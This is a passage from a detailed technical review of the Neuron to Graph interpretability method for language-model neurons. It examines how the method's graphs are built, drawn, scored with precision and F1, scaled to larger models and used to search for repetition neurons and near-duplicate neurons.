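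The sentence therefore matches two complete patterns. In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues return the value of the longest match, 0.6. In the longer paper, they return the highest value, 0.8.

In this example, both values are above 0.5, so both versions predict that the neuron fires. The choice of rule never affects whether the workshop version predicts that the neuron fires, because every value in its trie is above 0.5. The longer paper describes no such minimum. Pruning can halve the original activation, and augmentation can halve it again, so a pattern can enter the trie with a value of 0.25 even if the original text reached the neuron's maximum. If the value for "poured" were 0.3, the longest-match rule would predict that the neuron doesn't fire on this sentence, while taking the maximum would predict that it does, because "cup of tea" has a value of 0.8.

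With either version, adding a pattern can create new predicted firings but can't remove any. More examples can therefore help a graph find activations it missed, but not correct a pattern that is too general. Suppose the neuron is inactive on "tea" in "that's not my cup of tea", because nobody is drinking anything. The trie will still predict a firing, since it contains "cup of tea". N2G can't store this case as an exception, because the workshop version leaves out weak activations, and under the maximum rule a longer pattern with a low value would have no effect.

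Matching is also exact, so "mug of tea" gets a prediction of 0 unless an example or a variation contained "mug", even though "mug" is similar to "cup". Foote and colleagues suggest using token embeddings in future versions so that a node could match words with related meanings.

### Drawing the graph

A trie with many ignore nodes and repeated tokens is hard to read, so N2G simplifies it for display. It removes the ignore and end nodes, then merges nodes with the same token at the same depth. Tokens that activate the neuron are shown in red, brighter for higher activation, and context tokens in blue, brighter for higher importance. A bold outline marks tokens where a pattern can end.

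In the graph for the drinks neuron, "wine" and "tea" are red. A single blue "of" connects to both, with "glass", "bottle" and "cup" behind it. "Poured" connects directly to "tea".

The merged graph is much easier to read than the trie, but the two aren't equivalent. The trie has two separate nodes for "of", one connected to "glass" and "bottle" and the other to "cup". After merging, the graph no longer shows that "cup" belongs with "tea". A reader can trace six phrases through "of", pairing each of the three containers with each of the two drinks. Only three of these phrases are in the trie, which predicts 0 for "cup of wine", "glass of tea" and "bottle of tea".

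The problem can arise whenever two patterns share a middle token. If the trie contains "a x p" and "b x q", the picture also seems to show "b x p" and "a x q".

The picture may sometimes be more accurate than the trie. A neuron that responds to "glass of wine" and "cup of tea" could easily respond to "glass of tea" as well. But if the neuron is polysemantic and also responds to "Bank of England", the three uses of "of" would merge, and the picture would contain a path reading "cup of England". Unrelated behaviours can therefore look connected because they share a common word, although one published graph does keep phrases in three languages apart.

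A program could easily check all the routes through the picture that are missing from the trie by running the model on each, and then add those that activate the neuron. This would also improve the augmentation, because some of the new phrases would differ from every example by more than one token. The pseudocode in the longer paper's appendix includes a related step that searches for the combination of tokens with the highest activation, but the main text doesn't describe it.

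Removing the ignore nodes hides how far apart the tokens must be. In the picture, "poured" seems to be enough to activate the neuron on any later "tea". The trie actually requires exactly three tokens between them, so it matches "poured him some strong tea" but not "poured some tea" or "poured tea".

Foote and colleagues present this as an advantage. For the reptile neuron, where the distance to "idae" varies, they say the graph captures the key information while abstracting away that distance. That is true of the picture, and apparently of the neuron, but not of the trie as they describe it, where each ignore node stands for exactly one token. If the examples have "idae" 20, 34 and 51 tokens before the pivot, the trie won't match a text where it is 35 tokens before.

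Augmentation won't normally add the missing distances either, because it replaces one token with another and so keeps the text the same length. A trie built from ten examples will contain about ten distances at most. Adding a node that matches any number of tokens would make the trie consistent with the picture, but it might match too much.

This matters for the scores because N2G calculates them from the trie. A graph for a neuron like this one could look right and still miss most of the neuron's activations on new text. The picture can also suggest many combinations that the trie would never predict, so the scores don't test them.

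### Two published graphs

The simplest graph in the papers is for the layer 1 neuron that activates on "except". According to the caption, the neuron activates when "except" comes after any of the other tokens in the graph. So "except" is the red node, and any one of the blue nodes, which include "everyone", is enough context.

The main text of the longer paper describes the same graph the other way round, as activating on "everyone" with "except" as context. The caption is more likely to be correct, because the context has to come before the pivot and "everyone except" is the more common order in English. The workshop paper and the project's web page have the same caption.

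With only one layer of context, merging can't create false combinations, because each connection between two nodes is a complete pattern in the trie. The picture alone doesn't show how far apart the connected words are, so "everyone except" and "everyone in the room except" would look the same. It also doesn't show which words came from the training data and which the helper model suggested, though N2G measured the neuron's activation for both.

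A graph with no context needs more caution because two kinds of neuron could produce identical graphs. A single red node with a bold outline could belong to a neuron that activates on that token wherever it appears, or to an additive neuron whose cues N2G discarded.

In the appendix to the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues show a more complicated graph in which every path passes through the token "out". The neuron activates on either of two later tokens, but only if "out" and one of many possible tokens before it are present. It doesn't activate on "out" itself. Foote and colleagues call "out" a core token and describe it as a bottleneck. They suggest that shapes like this could help identify common types of neuron behaviour.

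A list of the tokens with the highest activations would omit "out", even though it is the only word that all the patterns share. The graph makes the word's role obvious.

But merging also loses the most information at the bottleneck. In the trie, the two activating tokens have separate branches, each with its own "out" and its own set of earlier tokens. If there were, say, ten earlier tokens, the picture would show 20 routes from an earlier token through "out" to an activating token. The trie might contain all 20, or as few as ten if each earlier token occurred with only one activating token.

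The graph is good evidence that "out" was necessary in the examples N2G used, because this holds on every branch of the trie. It is much weaker evidence that every earlier token will work with either activating token. Checking that would require looking at the trie or, better, running the neuron on the combinations.

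## Testing a graph's predictions against the neuron

Foote and colleagues test a graph by converting its predictions and the neuron's true activations into yes-or-no answers about whether the neuron fires on each token. They count the neuron as firing on a token if its activation there is more than half of its highest activation anywhere in the training data.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that the drinks neuron from the last section fires on 10 of the 1,000 tokens in a text. Its graph predicts 12 firings, and 8 of them are real. That leaves 4 false alarms and 2 missed firings. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts:

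precision = 8 / 12 = 0.67

recall = 8 / 10 = 0.80

F1 combines the two in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A graph with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

Accuracy, the share of all tokens that the graph gets right, is almost useless here. The graph above gets 994 of the 1,000 tokens right, but an empty graph that never predicts a firing gets 990. Foote and colleagues therefore score the firing tokens separately. Their workshop paper also reports scores for the non-firing tokens, which are 0.99 or 1.0 in every layer, as they would be for an empty graph.

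In the longer paper, Foote and colleagues report only the scores for firing, which they say they computed only on "the tokens that caused the neuron to fire". That would make every precision 1, because false alarms occur only on tokens where the neuron doesn't fire. The precision they report is much lower, so they must have counted false alarms on the other tokens too.

An explanation can easily score high on precision or recall alone. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active on pets and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" is too general, with a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" is too specific, with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67.

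They then checked 18 measures by damaging correct explanations, either randomly removing half of the labels marking where a concept was present or adding random ones until there were twice as many. A useful measure should fall in both cases. F1 fell for about 94% of neurons when labels were missing and for more than 99% when there were extra ones. Accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%, respectively, mostly because it depends on the many inputs where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. So F1 was a sensible choice for N2G, though a test that uses it can still be unfair.

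### How N2G scored

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues randomly split the 20 texts from Neuroscope, using ten to build the graph and ten to test it. They compared N2G with two simple baselines built from the same ten texts as the graph.

The token lookup baseline stores every token in the building texts with the highest activation the neuron reached on it, and predicts that activation wherever the token occurs again. This is too general because it ignores context. The 5-token lookup baseline is too specific. It stores each token with the five tokens before it, so it predicts a firing only when all six recur in the same order.

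The longer paper gives these results, averaged over all 3,072 neurons in each layer. Each cell shows N2G first, then the token lookup, then the 5-token lookup.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.44 / 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.17 |
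| 3 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.28 / 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.28 |

N2G has the highest F1 in every layer. It has slightly lower recall than the token lookup but much higher precision, which means that the context in the graphs helps predict the neuron's activations. This trade-off gets worse with depth. From layer 1 to layer 5, the precision gain falls from 0.28 to 0.18 and the recall loss grows from 0.08 to 0.13.

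N2G's recall also can't exceed the token lookup's. In the longer paper's version, a graph can predict a firing only on a token that was the pivot of a building text, and the lookup contains all of those pivots. In layer 5, the lookup misses 19% of firings because they are on tokens that the neuron never fired on in the building texts. N2G misses 32%. The other 13 points are firings on tokens that the neuron did fire on in the building texts, but that were never the pivot or now occur in a context the graph doesn't match. So well over half of N2G's misses in layer 5 come from having only ten building texts, and better handling of context wouldn't recover them.

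Foote and colleagues take the 5-token lookup's high precision, 0.97 on average, as a sign that N2G doesn't capture all of the relevant context, which is probably true. But the lookup requires six identical tokens, so it will often predict no firings at all for a neuron, and its precision is then undefined (0 divided by 0). With an average this high, they probably either left these neurons out or counted them as perfect. If they left them out, the average describes only the neurons whose examples repeat the same phrases.

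Foote and colleagues calculated F1 for each neuron and then averaged the results, so the F1 column can't be recomputed from the precision and recall columns. In layer 5, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.68 would give an F1 of 0.49, but the table has 0.37. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the average of individual F1 scores can never be higher than the F1 of the averaged precision and recall, and can be lower by as much as 0.5. For example, if one graph has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.33, but their average precision and recall are both 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the individual scores, as Foote and colleagues did, because the other method rewards lopsided errors.

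The gap between the two calculations depends on how much the balance of precision and recall varies from one neuron to another. For N2G, the gap grows steadily from about 0.07 in layer 0 to 0.12 in layer 5. The later layers therefore probably contain both graphs that are far too general and graphs that are far too strict, which the averages hide.

The workshop paper's results come from a random sample of 50 neurons per layer:

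| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The decline is much the same, but F1 is higher than in the longer paper in five of the six layers. If F1 varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 0.3 (a guess), an average over 50 neurons has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain the gap in most single layers. Chance explains less convincingly why precision is higher in all six. The two versions of N2G build and read their tries slightly differently, which may also have had an effect. The longer paper's figures are safer to quote because they cover every neuron.

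### Why the scores fall with depth

Foote and colleagues think that the neurons themselves become harder to describe in later layers. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts. A typical graph from layer 0 has a few activating tokens, each of which activates the neuron either alone or with one of a few possible earlier tokens. Neurons in later layers often respond to something more abstract, which many different tokens can express in many contexts. One graph from layer 3 in the workshop paper has long, intricate paths that all concern software licences. Foote and colleagues add that precision may fall because the graphs over-generalise, missing the finer points of the context.

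The baselines help separate these explanations. The token lookup's recall falls only from 0.89 to 0.81 in later layers, but it would fall much further if the main problem were the growing variety of tokens. Its precision falls by more than half, from 0.45 to 0.20, so a token that once made the neuron fire becomes a much less reliable sign that it will fire on that token again. N2G's precision also falls further than its recall. Context therefore seems to explain most of the decline. This fits with the way N2G discards cues whose effects add up, which leaves a graph with too few requirements.

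The results for the 5-token lookup are harder to interpret. Its recall doubles from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5, which Foote and colleagues attribute to later neurons depending on longer and more specific contexts. But that wouldn't by itself make the same six tokens recur. The neuron's strongest examples would also have to repeat each other word for word, as software licences do. Most of the rise also comes between layers 4 and 5, from 0.16 to 0.26, while the activation trajectories lengthen more gradually.

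If the examples contain copied passages, the random split is a problem for every method in the table. One copy of a licence could end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the test would then partly measure whether a graph matches text it was built from. Removing near-duplicates before splitting would show how much this matters.

Firing rates are another possible cause of the decline. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give a formula that connects precision to how common the thing to be detected is. In terms of neurons, let r be the share of tokens on which the neuron fires, R the recall, and F the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-firing tokens on which the graph wrongly predicts a firing. Then

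precision = R × r / [R × r + F × (1 − r)]

The numerator is the share of all tokens that are correctly predicted firings, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms. Precision depends on r, but recall and the false alarm rate don't.

Suppose two graphs both have a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Precision is 0.62 for the graph whose neuron fires on 1% of the test tokens, but only 0.29 for the graph whose neuron fires on 0.25% of them. A fourfold difference in firing rates could therefore produce a fall as large as the one in the table, even if the graphs were equally good at telling firing tokens from others. Foote and colleagues don't give firing rates by layer, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from this. They could easily have reported them, since the test already counts every firing.

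### From the strongest examples to ordinary text

The same formula matters even more for judging from the scores how well a graph would predict the neuron on text in general. The test texts are new to the graph, but like the texts used to build it, they are among those that activate the neuron most strongly. Most neurons would fire much less often in a random passage, and many would not fire at all.

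The workshop paper's results for layer 5 give a rough idea of the difference. The graphs there have an average recall of 0.67 on firing tokens and 0.99 on non-firing ones, so the false alarm rate is about 1%. With these values and the precision of 0.45, the formula gives a firing rate of about 1.2%, or one token in 80. This is only approximate because it treats averages over 50 neurons as if they belonged to one neuron.

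Suppose such a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 in ordinary text, and recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. A million tokens would contain 100 firings. The graph would find 67 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be about 0.7%.

| Firing rate | Precision with recall 0.67 and false alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 80 | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

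This is an illustration, not an estimate of N2G's performance. The firing rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the false alarm rate is rounded. The workshop paper would report any false alarm rate from 0.5% to 1.5% as 0.99, so from rounding alone, the last precision could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.3%. Most importantly, nobody measured the false alarm rate on ordinary text.

The false alarm rate would probably be lower on random text. A passage in which the drinks neuron fires strongly is likely to be about wine, so it will contain the word "wine" many times, including in places where the neuron doesn't fire, which is where a graph raises false alarms. Most random passages don't mention wine, and a graph can't raise a false alarm without one of its activating tokens. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, precision at one firing in 10,000 would be about 40%. But the false alarm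 rate has to fall by roughly the same factor as the firing rate to keep precision the same.

High scores on non-firing tokens are therefore less reassuring than they look. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector that finds every real case and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If there is one real case for every 100 others, half of its detections are wrong. The workshop paper's recall on non-firing tokens is also called specificity. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people tend to misread specificity when real cases are rare.

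Even N2G's lead over the baselines might not hold on ordinary text. Brabec and colleagues show that changing only the frequency of real cases can reverse which of two detectors has the higher F1. In layer 5, N2G has a higher F1 than the 5-token lookup because it finds far more of the firings, but the lookup raises far fewer false alarms, which matters more as firings become rarer. If neurons fire on 1.2% of the test tokens, as assumed earlier, the false alarm rates implied by the longer paper's table would give N2G an F1 of about 0.01 and the lookup about 0.08 at one firing in 10,000 tokens. Both scores are terrible, and the lookup's recall would surely fall in text that doesn't repeat the same phrases. Still, N2G's lead in the table holds only for texts like those in the test.

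### What a single threshold discards

N2G stores an activation at the end of every path, but the test uses it only to decide whether the neuron fires, with a threshold of half the maximum activation. A prediction of 0.95 is therefore counted as correct when the true value is 0.51, while a prediction of 0.52 is counted as a false positive when the true value is 0.48. The results don't show how close the stored activations are to the true ones.

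Defining the threshold by the maximum also makes it depend on a single token. If a neuron reaches 10 on one strange token and no more than 4 anywhere else, only that token counts as a firing in the training set. If the text containing it is among the ten used to build the graph, the test texts contain no firings and recall is undefined. Any firing the graph predicts in the test texts then counts as a false positive, even on tokens where the neuron reaches 4.

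Correlation requires no threshold. It measures how closely the predicted activations rise and fall with the true ones across all tokens. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng compared measures on neurons whose correct explanation was known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They checked how reliably each measure scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 and F1 reached 0.81. They suggest that turning activations into yes-or-no values loses useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

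A better measure doesn't correct for a biased choice of texts, however. In the test with extra labels, correlation fell, as it should, for nearly every neuron when it was computed on all the inputs. It fell for only about 60% of neurons when half the inputs came from the strongest activations and half were random. The random half was too small to contain many inputs that an overly general explanation would get wrong.

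### What a fair test would contain

The most obvious addition is ordinary text. This would take little work, because one run of the model over a million random tokens gives the activations of all 18,432 neurons, and each graph makes its own predictions. Explanations that people have to apply are much harder to test. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that checking one explanation of one vision neuron against a whole set of images would cost about $600 with three raters per image. For a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000, a million tokens would contain about 100 firings, enough to estimate a recall of 0.67 to within about 9 percentage points. Neurons that fire less often would need a larger sample.

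Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare events. In the same paper, Oikarinen and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which picks more of the informative inputs and then gives each one less weight in the result. If a kind of input is ten times as common in the sample as in reality, it counts for a tenth as much. This gave the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth of the labels. Brabec and colleagues also advise against copying the real proportions in a test set, since it may then contain too few real cases. They recommend measuring recall and the false alarm rate as precisely as possible, then using the formula to calculate precision at any firing rate. This method works for N2G only if the non-firing tokens in the test are typical of ordinary text, and those in a neuron's strongest examples are not.

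Another approach is to look for each kind of error where it is most likely to occur. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. To find false alarms, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it. For 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in the original test, where 1 is perfect, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, with an average F1 of 0.56.

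These figures aren't comparable with N2G's, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero and chose the mixture of texts themselves. But their explanation of how the original test missed so many errors is useful. That test used ten texts for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and an explanation claims it responds to "2000" and "2001", the mistake shows up only in texts that contain "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of finding one among the five random texts is about 0.5%.

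N2G's test has a similar weakness, since it can reveal a false alarm only if the ten test texts happen to contain words that trigger one. False alarms would be easy to search for, because a graph is a list of exact patterns. A program could find every place in a large corpus where the graph predicts a firing, pick 100 at random, and run the model on those passages. The share where the neuron really fires would estimate the graph's precision on ordinary text, even if the neuron's firing rate is unknown. Finding misses would take longer, because the model would have to run over enough text to collect the neuron's firings.

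Work on sparse autoencoders now uses more varied test sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses separate articles for writing explanations and for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. For each feature, the test includes up to 50 activating examples, spread across the full range of activation strengths, and 50 random inactive ones. It also includes up to 50 harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar effect on the model is active.

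Good hard cases for a neuron graph would be texts that contain an activating token in almost the right context, such as "price of wine" and "that's not my cup of tea" for the drinks neuron. Running the augmentation step on the test half of the examples and keeping the rejected substitutions would supply many texts like "price of wine". These texts would test whether the graph's context requirements are strict enough.

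## Graphs for every neuron: cost, search and comparison

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in their six-layer model in about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4, a fairly modest GPU, which works out to about 9.4 seconds per neuron. With a full set of graphs, a researcher can ask questions about the whole model, such as which neurons depend on a certain word or which behave alike.

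### What takes the time

N2G spends its time running the model over and over on short texts. Let L be the number of tokens left after pruning, m the number of important tokens among them, and k the number of substitutes that N2G tries for each important token. One activating example then needs roughly these runs:

| Step | Runs of the model | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pivot | 1 | 1,024 |
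| Pruning | L | L(L + 1) / 2 |
| Masking | L | L² |
| Substitution | m × k | m × k × L |

With three important tokens and ten substitutes for each, a text that prunes to 10 tokens needs 51 runs, which process about 1,500 tokens in total. A text that prunes to 200 tokens needs 431 runs and about 67,000 tokens. For pruning and masking, the number of runs grows in proportion to context length, and the number of tokens processed grows with its square. Substitution needs the same number of runs at any context length, but each run takes longer in longer contexts. It also needs one DistilBERT run for each important token.

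Foote and colleagues don't specify whether N2G repeats the masking on every variation it keeps. If it does, 30 variations of a ten-token text would add 300 runs, and checking variations would take up most of the computation.

With 51 runs per text and ten texts per neuron, 9.4 seconds per neuron works out to about 18 milliseconds per run. A T4 can process ten tokens through such a small model much faster, so the fixed overhead of starting many tiny runs probably took up most of the 48 hours. Running them in batches would help, and masking is especially well suited to batching because all of its texts have the same length.

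### Larger models

The simplest extrapolation keeps the time per graph at 9.4 seconds and changes only the number of graphs. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, according to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine more recent models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, an average of just under a million per model.

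| What to explain | Number of graphs | Time on one T4 |
|---|---|---|
| The six-layer model | 18,432 | 2 days |
| Llama 3 8B | 458,752 | 50 days |
| Average model of Neuronpedia's nine | about 956,000 | 104 days |
| All nine models | 8.6 million | 2.6 years |
| An autoencoder with 16 million features | 16 million | 4.8 years |

These times are manageable. Each graph is independent of the others, so 1,000 GPUs could finish all 16 million in under two days.

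But 9.4 seconds is too low for a larger model. Llama 3 8B has roughly 190 times as many parameters as the six-layer model, which has 42 million, according to DeepDecipher's code page. If the time per run grew in proportion, the graphs for Llama 3 8B would take about 25 years on a T4. The overhead of starting a run doesn't grow with the model, so the real figure is probably between 50 days and 25 years.

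Llama's neurons are also gated, so building one graph per sign combination would take up to four times as much computation. The input for this already exists for OLMo-7B, because Gerstner and Schütze have published the 16 strongest examples for each combination in every neuron.

The 48 hours also exclude the search for activating examples, which Nanda had already done for Neuroscope. If a typical text prunes to 10 tokens, building all the graphs meant processing about 270 million tokens, while Nanda's search covered 2 billion. Graph building makes up a larger share of the processing in larger models, because one search covers every neuron but each neuron needs its own graph. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* searched 4 million segments of 128 tokens, or 512 million tokens. Building graphs from those segments would mean processing about 2.7 billion.

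### Searching by token

Users can search the graphs by activating token, context token or both. For example, searching for "except" as the activating token and "everyone" as a context token would find the layer 1 neuron described earlier.

Searching the activating examples instead of the graphs would be much less useful. Each neuron's 20 texts on Neuroscope contain about 20,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the neuron, so a search for a common word would match almost every neuron. When Garde and colleagues searched the graphs for a six-layer model, "the" matched 1,976 neurons, "he" 254, "she" 126 and "dream" 4.

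If a search for a word finds no neurons, that is weak evidence that no neuron responds to it, because each graph draws on only about ten texts and leaves out cues whose effects add up. Matches in later layers are also less reliable because the graphs are less accurate there.

Foote and colleagues used the search to find many neurons related to import statements, which programmers use to load existing code into a program. They show graphs for three of these neurons. Two are in layer 2, where one responds to the basic import syntax of the programming language Go and the other to that of Python. The third, in layer 4, responds to imports of popular Python packages. Fixed syntax suits N2G because the same tokens recur in the same order.

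Foote and colleagues suggest that a neuron like the one in layer 4 could combine several earlier neurons, each responding to one package, so that it activates whenever any of them does. They didn't test this. A direct test would be to find an earlier neuron that responds to one package, set its activation to zero, and check whether the layer 4 neuron stops responding to that package but still responds to the others.

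### A neuron for repeated sequences

Another search was for graphs in which the same token is both an activating token and a context token. It found many neurons that activate on repeated tokens. One of these neurons responds to many apparently unrelated tokens, but only if they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab...ab".

Foote and colleagues say it appears to be an "in-context learning neuron". In-context learning is a model's ability to use information earlier in its prompt to predict later tokens. Much of the research on it concerns induction heads, which are parts of attention layers that look for an earlier copy of the current sequence and predict that it will continue the same way. After "abc...ab", an induction head makes "c" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, in both large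 and small models.

The graph provides some evidence that the neuron depends on repetition. Its context tokens passed the masking test, so the earlier copies must have affected the neuron's activation in the texts that N2G used.

But a trie can't express the rule "any token that has occurred before". It can only list particular tokens, so it will predict no activation on a new repeated sequence, even if the neuron responds strongly. A person looking at the graph inferred that this neuron detects repetition in general, and N2G's precision and recall don't test that inference. If the inference is right, this graph should score badly on new text.

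The first test is to generate random sequences of tokens, repeat each one, and check whether the neuron is active on the second copy and inactive on the first. Shuffling the second copy would also help. If the neuron stays active, it responds to repeated tokens in any order.

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, used a similar comparison to find neurons in four language models. They had each model generate 1,000 texts that fell into repetition, then averaged every neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after:

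Δ = (average activation after) − (average activation before)

Only a few neurons had a very high Δ. This method is a better way to find them than searching graphs for shared tokens, because it covers all neurons at once and doesn't depend on which tokens repeat.

A neuron that reliably detects repetition may have no effect on whether the model keeps repeating. Hiraoka and Inui therefore set the activations of their repetition neurons to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and was more effective than switching off random neurons. They also found that adding 1 to the neurons' activations made many non-repetitive texts start repeating. Adding 1 to random neurons' activations often did this too, though for fewer texts, so switching neurons off is the more convincing test.

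Repetitive output is different from in-context learning, so Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the connection between them in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to classify another input as patterned, such as "XHXH", or unpatterned, such as "ZEWF". The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn the task from the examples.

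Switching off up to 250 repetition neurons in the late layers reduced recall on patterned inputs by up to 60%. Doing the same in the early and middle layers had only a modest effect. Removing three or more induction heads reduced recall by about 75% on the tasks with letters.

However, recall on unpatterned inputs tended to rise when Doan and colleagues switched off the neurons. Some of the drop in recall on patterned inputs may therefore come from the model answering "patterned" less often, which could happen even if it still tells the two kinds apart equally well. Averaging the two recalls would help distinguish these effects.

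A similar experiment on the neuron that Foote and colleagues found would be quite easy. Language models normally predict the second copy of a random sequence much better than the first, because they can copy it. One could set the neuron to zero and measure how much of this improvement disappears, then do the same for equally active neurons in the same layer as a comparison. One neuron's effect may be too small to detect, in which case one could zero it together with the other repetition neurons found by the search.

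Switching off the model's induction heads would then show whether the neuron depends on them. It isn't safe to assume that it does. Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in the Pythia and Llama models they compared.

### Sixty similar pairs

Foote and colleagues also compared every pair of neuron graphs. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the two neurons' sets of activating tokens and between their sets of context tokens, and counted the neurons as similar if both overlaps were above 90%.

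With 18,432 neurons, the number of pairs is

18,432 × 18,431 / 2 = 169,860,096

Only 60 of these 170 million pairs passed. They involve at most 120 neurons, or 0.65% of the model. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 have identical graphs, and Foote and colleagues describe the two neurons as behaving identically.

Because the overlap must exceed 90%, two sets of the same size must be identical unless they contain at least 11 tokens each. Two ten-token sets that differ in one token overlap by exactly 90%, which isn't enough.

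The test could easily miss two identical neurons. They would have the same 20 texts on Neuroscope, but if N2G builds each graph from its own random half of these, the graphs will share only five texts on average. Unless the texts keep repeating the same phrases, the token sets will overlap by much less than 90%. The true number of near-duplicates could therefore be far higher than 60.

The test can also match neurons that behave differently, because it ignores how the tokens connect. Suppose one neuron activates on "wine" after "glass" and on "tea" after "cup", while another activates on "tea" after "glass" and on "wine" after "cup". Both have the activating tokens "wine" and "tea" and the context tokens "glass" and "cup", so their overlap is 100% even though they have no pattern in common.

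Identical graphs would rule out this mistake, but they still describe only a few of each neuron's strongest examples. Two neurons could share their strongest pattern and differ in everything that activates them more weakly. They could also depend on different cues that N2G discarded, or have the same graph because their examples contain copies of the same document.

Measuring the similarity directly would take little compute. One could run the model on a million random tokens and calculate the correlation between the two neurons' activations for each of the 60 pairs. The same data would reveal highly correlated pairs that the graphs missed.

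Two neurons with the same activation on every token can still have different effects on the model, because each has its own output vector. If one is in layer 1 and the other is in layer 4, only the first can influence layers 2 and 3.

### Superposition or dropout?

Foote and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the similar pairs. The first is superposition, since two neurons that help represent the same feature would both respond to it.

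Superposition wouldn't usually produce near-copies, though. Each neuron takes part in several features, and two neurons that share one would normally differ in the others, so their graphs should overlap only partly. Superposition could still explain the near-copies if the shared feature produces all of both neurons' strongest activations and the other features produce only weaker ones.

The second explanation is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. This favors representing important features in more than one neuron, so that losing any one neuron does little harm. Dropout would explain near-copies more directly, but only if this model was trained with it, which Foote and colleagues don't mention.

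The two neurons could also have different functions. The neuron in layer 4 might detect the same phrase as the one in layer 1 because the model uses it again for another purpose, or it might respond to the earlier neuron's output.

Several tests could separate these possibilities:

- If one neuron is a backup for the other, their output vectors should point in similar directions, and switching off both should do much more damage than switching off either one.
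- If superposition is responsible, their weaker activations should reveal different secondary features.
- If the later neuron reads the earlier one's output, switching off the earlier one should reduce the later one's activation.

The answer matters for removing unwanted behaviour. Foote and colleagues suggest using similar graphs to find all the neurons that contribute to behaviour such as toxic output, so that researchers can switch them off together. This would work well if the neurons are backup copies. If the feature is in superposition, the other neurons that carry it may have quite different graphs, and switching them off would also damage their other features.

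Comparing every pair of neurons gets harder as models grow, because the number of pairs increases with the square of the number of neurons. An autoencoder with 16 million features has about 128 trillion pairs. An index of which graphs contain each token would avoid most of these comparisons, since two graphs must share an activating token to pass the test.

### DeepDecipher

In 2023, Garde and colleagues made the graphs available through DeepDecipher, a website with a page for each neuron. Its API lets other programs request the same data. The pages combine N2G's graphs and lists of similar neurons with examples from Neuroscope. For two GPT-2 models, they also include explanations written by GPT-4. At the time, only solu-6l-pile had neuron graphs.

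Garde and colleagues measured 388 requests per second for graph data. At that rate, a program could download all 18,432 graphs in under a minute, compared with the 48 hours needed to build them.

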